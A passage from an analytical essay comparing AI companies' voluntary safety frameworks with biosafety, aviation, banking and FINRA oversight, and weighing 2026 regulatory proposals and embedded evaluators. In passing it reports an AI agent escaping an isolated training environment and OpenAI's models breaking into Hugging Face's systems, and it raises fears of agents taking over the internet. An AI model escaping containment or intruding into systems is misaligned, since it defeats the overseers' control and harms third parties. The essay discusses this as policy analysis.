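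According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the existing guidelines with the draft, NIH must currently approve lower containment for any project. The draft therefore gives local committees more freedom over moderate risks, while NIH keeps control of new exceptions for the most serious ones.

### Where AI models differ from pathogens

Anthropic wanted the comparison with biosafety to show that precautions should be proportionate to danger and that a developer should choose them in advance. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called this "proportional protection" in 2024. Biosafety supports both ideas. A university would waste money if it handled baker's yeast in sealed suits, and it has to build a suitable lab before a dangerous sample arrives. Even the rules for moving down a level are similar. Risk groups take account of vaccines and treatments, and Anthropic's 2023 policy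 allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved.

Anthropic itself pointed out the main weakness of the comparison with biosafety. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, while the higher AI Safety Levels described systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it".

Biologists also have rules for unknown organisms, however. An organism is not harmless just because it is missing from NIH's lists. If someone combines genetic sequences from several sources, the draft tells staff to assume at first that each will work as it did in its original host. If a new agent has no recommended containment level, NIH must choose one before the work starts. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

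But unknown agents are the exception in biology, whereas every frontier model is partly unknown until its developer has trained and tested it. A company that handled every new model as if it required the equivalent of BSL-4 would never release anything. Developers have to estimate a model's danger from unfinished versions, and Anthropic has found that even tests on a finished model can leave the level of danger unclear.

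Biosafety also has a different aim from AI deployment. It is meant to keep pathogens inside a building, and NIH's draft leaves deliberate release outside containment to other rules, whereas an AI company wants millions of people to use its product. Anthropic recognised this difference in its 2023 policy by separating "containment risks", such as theft of a model, from "deployment risks", such as misuse by customers. The biosafety levels offer a precedent for containment risks, but almost none for filters, jailbreaks or customer accounts, and still less for open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model.

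The most important difference for self-governance is who can approve weaker safeguards. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it needed only its own board's approval. A university would need NIH's permission to relax containment for a Risk Group 3 virus for the first time. NIH's draft also requires institutions to report serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they know of them, and to post incident reports on a public website.

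The companies can reasonably reply that most biosafety decisions still happen inside the institution. The committee belongs to the university, and the manual is only advice. So the biosafety system does support letting the people who do dangerous work assess it themselves, but under a public standard, with outsiders on the committee, an outside decision on the most dangerous exceptions, and funding that the institution can lose.

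### What became of the ASLs

The original ASLs blurred the distinction between risk groups and biosafety levels. Anthropic said in 2023 that "ASL" meant mainly a set of safeguards, but it also referred to an "ASL-3 model". In October 2024 it began using "Capability Thresholds" for what a model could do and "ASL" only for the safeguards. This sensible correction brought the policy closer to biosafety practice.

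In February 2026, version 3.0 then moved away from the numbered levels and replaced most of the lists of future controls with standards for a developer's arguments. According to an appendix, Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the safeguards on existing models, so the levels have not gone past ASL-3.

Biologists share some of Anthropic's dislike of lists. The CDC and NIH manual treats risk assessment as its core principle because no single document could cover every combination of risk and precaution. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House replaced oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the research. NIH has also asked whether risk groups are still useful.

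Yet the biosafety manual still lists what a BSL-4 laboratory must contain, so an inspector who suspects that staff are cutting corners can check whether the shower works. For the most dangerous future models, Anthropic has kept the risk assessment but dropped the list of required controls, so an inspector would have to judge the quality of an argument. Dropping the list may be unavoidable while nobody knows which controls will work, but it makes an independent judge more important than in biology.

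### Testing cars, aircraft and drugs before sale

When Anthropic announced its first policy, it also compared the policy to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft, where companies aim to show that a product is safe before they sell it. This comparison fits a commercial AI model better than the biosafety one does, because the model is meant for use outside the lab.

The three industries that AI companies usually mention here have quite different rules in the United States:

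- Carmakers certify their own vehicles, but against standards the government has written. The regulator buys cars to test and can order a recall.
- An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new design to airlines, and the FAA can ground the aircraft later.
- A drug company runs its own trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA can also stop a trial before the first patient takes part.

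The company frameworks most closely resemble the system for cars, since the developer tests its own product and declares it safe, but they lack that system's government standard and power of recall. They are less like the systems for aircraft and drugs, where the company has to convince someone outside the company. In 2023 Anthropic promised to demonstrate safety rigorously, but it had to convince only its own executives and board.

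Aviation also shows how demanding "rigorously" can be. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA expects a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any given hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

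An AI developer can't safely multiply its safeguards' failure rates in the same way. Suppose a filter, a monitor and a model's own refusal training each miss one attack in 1,000. The chance of all three missing an attack would be one in a billion only if their failures were independent, and a disguise that fools the filter may well fool the others. Unlike bad weather, attackers also look for a method that works and then repeat it. The comparison with aircraft is therefore stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse, which many of the frameworks' safeguards are meant to stop.

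An AI company also gets less pressure from its customers to be careful than an aircraft maker does, which is a reason to rely more on a regulator. Anthropic wrote that pre-market testing "ultimately benefits customers". That is true of passengers, who stop buying tickets when they think an aircraft is unsafe, but most victims of a biological weapon made with an AI model's help would never have used the model.

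By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reached a similar conclusion. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cars, aircraft and drugs were the best analogy for AI at its present stage, and that governments should model their regulation on agencies like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release. He explained that he had previously supported only transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

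Amodei also worries in his essay that the FDA will be too slow for the new drugs that AI helps to discover, since a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process. He wants the FDA to move faster and AI to get more scrutiny, which is consistent because he thinks AI carries dangers that most medicines don't. But AI companies release new models every few months, so an AI regulator could copy the FDA's power to refuse approval, though not its timetable.

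A regulator can also depend too much on the company it oversees, as the FAA did with Boeing. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the legal power that the AI frameworks lack, but it relied on Boeing's account of a flight control system that the agency did not fully understand. A regulator of frontier AI would be tempted to do the same, since the developers know far more about their models than anyone else.

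### Supervisors inside banks

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. At the largest American banks, examiners from federal agencies work on site or follow one bank full time. They have a legal right to see the bank's records. If they find serious problems, their agencies can order changes, impose fines and remove executives.

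AI evaluators would have similar access but less power. As a first step, Anthropic promised to let in outside organisations such as METR, which can report what it finds but cannot order anyone to fix it. Anthropic could also withdraw the invitation. Amodei did ask governments to require other developers to do the same, which would make the arrangement more like the one in banking.

Bank examiners usually have to keep their findings secret, partly to avoid frightening depositors, while AI evaluators may be able to publish theirs. This may give evaluators an advantage, since publicity can work where formal power is missing, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests. Formal power does not always work either. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023, but they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

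### A regulator that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members fund it through fees.

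FINRA is the closest of these precedents to self-regulation, but it has far more force than a company framework. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm usually can't continue in that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent of this mandatory membership, outside discipline or government oversight.

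Even with those powers, FINRA has many critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

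Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, has said that FINRA's fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Suppose that following a rule would cost a firm $10 million a year, and that ignoring it carries a one in four chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, so the firm saves money by taking the risk. A broker can at least compensate the customers it has cheated, but the AI frameworks are about harms that nobody can put right afterwards. A similar body for AI would therefore need to stop a release before it happens instead of relying on fines.

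Industry funding would probably also cause more trouble in AI than in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and few of them could damage its budget alone. A body for frontier AI might depend on four or five companies for most of its money. Hassabis argues that it needs substantial funds to hire good researchers and buy computing power, and that most of this will probably have to come from industry. He also wants independent experts on its board. Those are fair points, but a compulsory fee set by law would raise the same money with less risk of a large company threatening to withhold it.

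Hassabis also proposed that developers submit models for testing voluntarily at first. The tests would become a condition of selling in the United States once they had proved effective. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's proposal, under which a federal agency could block a release from the start.

### From borrowing the tests to borrowing the regulator

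The companies' comparisons have changed over time. In 2023 Anthropic borrowed numbered levels from biosafety and the idea of testing before sale from carmaking and aviation, but not NIH's power over dangerous exceptions or the FAA's certificate. In 2026 Amodei and Hassabis pointed to the regulators themselves.

The change is clearest at Anthropic, and there are exceptions. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, before OpenAI had a framework, but by 2025 he had turned against government approval. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors came after his essay about the FAA, yet the part that Anthropic could carry out alone again copied the supervisors' method without their legal power. Only a government can grant that power, so some of the early omissions were unavoidable. Anthropic could still have given outsiders a vote on its decisions, as NIH's draft does for biosafety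 committees.

Amodei explains the change by saying that the dangers were too unclear for binding rules in 2023. The early history of biosafety rules for genetic research makes this explanation less convincing. In 1974 scientists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they did not know whether the results would be dangerous. They proposed precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and NIH issued its first guidelines in 1976. Nobody had fallen ill from such an experiment. The early rules were strict, and NIH relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

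This history partly supports the AI companies' case, since the scientists who did the work also drafted the first precautions. But NIH, a public body, took over within about a year, while the hazards were still hypothetical. It could act quickly because it paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants the same control over them has to legislate.

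## What follows when companies say voluntary rules are not enough?

OpenAI's leaders asked for public control of advanced AI before any of the four companies had a framework. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". They added that they did not yet know how to design it. Since then, executives have said that voluntary rules don't bind rivals, lack outside checks, and are too slow to keep up with AI.

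### What the executives have admitted

In 2023, just after seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that careful developers could not protect the public by themselves, because "not every actor will behave responsibly". In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he suggested that the law should require every developer to run such tests, and that models should have to pass them before release. He accepted that this could substantially slow AI development, but said a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

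Amodei returned to an old position in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that transparency laws had "felt like all that was possible", but that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models had made the danger undeniable. He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power, and the government to have the power to block a release. He also worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

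Amodei's explanation that the dangers were too unclear for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 fits poorly with his Senate testimony, in which he asked for binding tests while conceding that the science of testing was "in its infancy". In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic asked legislators for less than Amodei, its chief executive, had told the Senate was needed. He may well have been right that nothing stronger could pass, but that is a political rather than a scientific reason for asking for less.

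Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a standards body was mainly about outside checking, since the body would bind rivals only once its tests became compulsory. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea.

In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, but warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He was presumably thinking of competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the same month that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement would be hard to reach.

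That month, OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Altman then argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council.

### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because a single company that stops following voluntary rules can endanger the public (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

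One company's good behaviour does little to reduce the risk that another company breaks its safety rules. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its rules. The chance that all five keep them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one company made its own compliance certain, that chance would rise only to about 66%. A law that raised every company's chance to 98% would raise the chance that all five comply to about 90%.

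Amodei suggested five principles for such a law:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases and also internal training.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
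- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

This outline is tougher than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier. Amodei now wanted licensed evaluators instead of self-certified ones, and a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models instead of a court's decision. However, he called the essay an early outline of possible legislation, and general principles are easier to support than specific legal provisions.

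Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

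To measure progress, they backed perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

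A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be easier to agree on than a list of dangerous abilities because it is a single number. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

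OpenAI's proposal also leaves out the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. As it stands, the proposal is another voluntary commitment that several companies would share.

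### Where Meta stands

Meta does not appear to have made a comparable admission. Zuckerberg's August essay warned against delaying American releases by even a month, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's case for slowing down. Summer Yue, who can approve Meta's releases, signed the employees' letter in July, but the letter did not commit the company to anything.

Meta has accepted some of the same outside checks as its rivals without conceding that self-regulation falls short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Meta also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord.

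Google's position is less certain than Hassabis's essay suggests, because he wrote it as head of DeepMind, and Fortune has since reported that he would give up that post.

### What evaluators can see and what they can publish

While they wait for a law, Anthropic and OpenAI offer to let embedded outside evaluators check their work. This is sensible because a company can do so even though it cannot force its rivals to behave well.

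Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study that information and tell the public their conclusions.

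METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

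The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on whether progress has doubled in speed. Without METR's access, the public would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

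Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could make the race faster. But Anthropic itself chose what to remove. An outside body with no stake in the result could make that choice instead and apply the same test to every developer.

OpenAI has been slower and more cautious. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wants assessors to follow, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Security researchers often give companies such time so that attackers cannot exploit an unrepaired flaw. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company broke a promise, since the public needs to know that at once.

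OpenAI's four-organisation pilot followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating to a weaker commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to full access.

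### Why the companies keep their voluntary frameworks

Someone who says voluntary rules are insufficient can still think they are worth having. If Anthropic and OpenAI abandoned their frameworks, no federal law would replace them. OpenAI's framework required it to halt work on a Critical model, which none of the American state laws would have required.

Amodei defends Anthropic's voluntary measures as "first steps" towards the rules he wants in law, and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. He believes Anthropic can still draw other companies towards safer practices. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

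In *Our principles*, OpenAI similarly says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. It has not said what would start such a period or who would decide that it was over.

This defence is most convincing when the voluntary step resembles the law the company is asking for. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are fairly close to that law, but its waiting period is much shorter. Amodei suggests that a law might make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic has promised to wait 14. At 60 to 90 days per model, the waits would add up to a year after four to six models, compared with 26 models at 14 days each. Amodei could answer that a longer wait is safe only if everyone observes it. That fits his argument, but it also means that Anthropic's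 promise gives the public only a small part of the protection he thinks the public needs.

### Candour that costs money

On the most favourable reading, the executives mean what they say. Companies that want to avoid regulation do not usually tell legislators that nobody should trust them. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders also began saying so in 2023, when few politicians were pressing them to accept binding tests.

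They have also accepted delays to their own work. Besides the August slowdown, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had got out of an isolated training environment. Constantin reports that the company says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, and Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

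OpenAI's August slowdown is more impressive because the company had strong reasons to keep going. Investors were already disappointed with its growth, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

Outsiders still cannot be sure what a company gave up by pausing or why it paused. The same report mentions commenters who wondered whether safety might become a convenient explanation for training runs that had gone badly. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, so pausing some training may have had a practical benefit. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the August measures were "not a pause on all research,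 training, or customer-facing products". None of this shows that the safety reason was false. But a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if somebody independent can confirm its size, which is another reason to give evaluators access to training records as well as finished models.

### Rules that suit the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation shaped to serve the companies it regulates. A company can seek such regulation even when it sincerely fears the danger.

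One argument for Sacks's charge is that Anthropic already publishes risk assessments, pays for strong security and hosts evaluators, so a law requiring all this would change little there but could be a heavy burden on a newcomer. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. Amodei also wants stronger export controls on chips and a block on China's remote access to data centres. Those measures would shield American developers from Chinese competition, though they may also protect the public.

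The companies' best answer is to exempt small developers. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wanted strict oversight only for the most powerful systems and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Amodei's June proposal also covers only models above a computing-power threshold. He also wants to limit the government's blocking power to four kinds of risk and protect against political favouritism in its use.

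A threshold helps start-ups that build modest products, but not new companies that want to compete at the frontier. How a speed limit affects those new companies depends largely on its design. A shared ceiling on ability, like the adjustable ones Altman and Brockman propose, would stop the leader first and let others catch up until developers agreed to raise it. A limit on every company's rate of progress could preserve the leader's advantage indefinitely. Amodei's fifth principle could mean either, so Sacks's charge is hard to judge until Amodei writes the rule in detail.

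Amodei acknowledged in September that critics had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it supported regulation. His proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, a power that a company seeking only a competitive advantage would be unwise to create. But the leaked draft had narrowed that power considerably, so the charge has some basis.

### Should the people who admit the problem set the pace?

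Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that sincerity does not make him a suitable person to design the rules. A company's leaders will tend to choose safeguards they find acceptable, and can revise a voluntary plan when it hinders them.

Karpf applies this to embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less, they may eventually apply to work for the company they are checking. If they earn as much, the money may come from people with a stake in the industry. Karpf compares the result with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

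Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

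Some of these problems have partial answers. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At $400,000 each, that would pay about 177 people for a year, though METR has many other projects to fund. OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which could discourage evaluators from moving straight into a job at the company. METR has also been willing to correct Anthropic's public account of its research speed, which suggests that social ties have not kept METR from speaking up.

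None of these answers gives METR the authority it lacks. Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report and lose only some of its reputation. Amodei replies that governments should make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf is somewhat unfair to Amodei when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had asked for government power over releases three months earlier.

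Karpf's broader point still holds after that correction, because a company can be right that it needs a regulator and still be the wrong one to define that regulator's powers. He cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The FTC has since confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Such an investigation does not depend on a company inviting regulation or proposing its wording.

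### The bills that would test the companies

A company reveals more by supporting a specific bill than by publishing principles, especially if the bill would burden it. Transformer describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further, as Reason reported in November.

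| | What sets it apart | What a leading developer would give up by supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The chance to replace stricter state laws with one federal law |
| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Control over its release dates |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on the growth of abilities | Control over who inspects it and how fast it advances, and some protection from lawsuits |
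| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Its main research goal |

None of the four companies appears to have endorsed any of these proposals, but their statements suggest where they would agree and object. The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's outline because it includes embedded evaluators and limits on speed, but liability is not among his five principles. If the draft's liability rule had applied in July, Hugging Face could presumably have sought damages from OpenAI for the breach.

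The MONITOR Act would require something like the licence that Altman requested in 2023, but in 2025 he called prior approval of this kind disastrous. The Sanders and Casar bill conflicts with the positions of both Anthropic and OpenAI, because Amodei rejects a pause and Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI might also object that the three less drastic proposals leave stronger state laws in place, because its *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues for a single national system.

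If the companies are being candid, they should support a bill with most of what they have asked for, even if it also imposes liability or leaves state laws in place. If they mainly want favourable rules, they will probably praise the testing requirements while lobbying to remove the liability provisions and override state laws. Karpf's argument leads to a different test, which is whether the companies accept a regulator whose powers they did not help to define.

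A company that expects a veto could still endorse a strict bill with little risk of having to obey it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate. A company would take a greater risk by lobbying Republicans to override a veto, or by adopting the bill's terms itself, for example by letting a government agency choose its evaluators and review their redactions.

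A law might also come too late for the dangers the companies describe. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Amodei feared in September that a group of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if Congress acted in January, the companies' voluntary measures would have to cover at least part of that gap.
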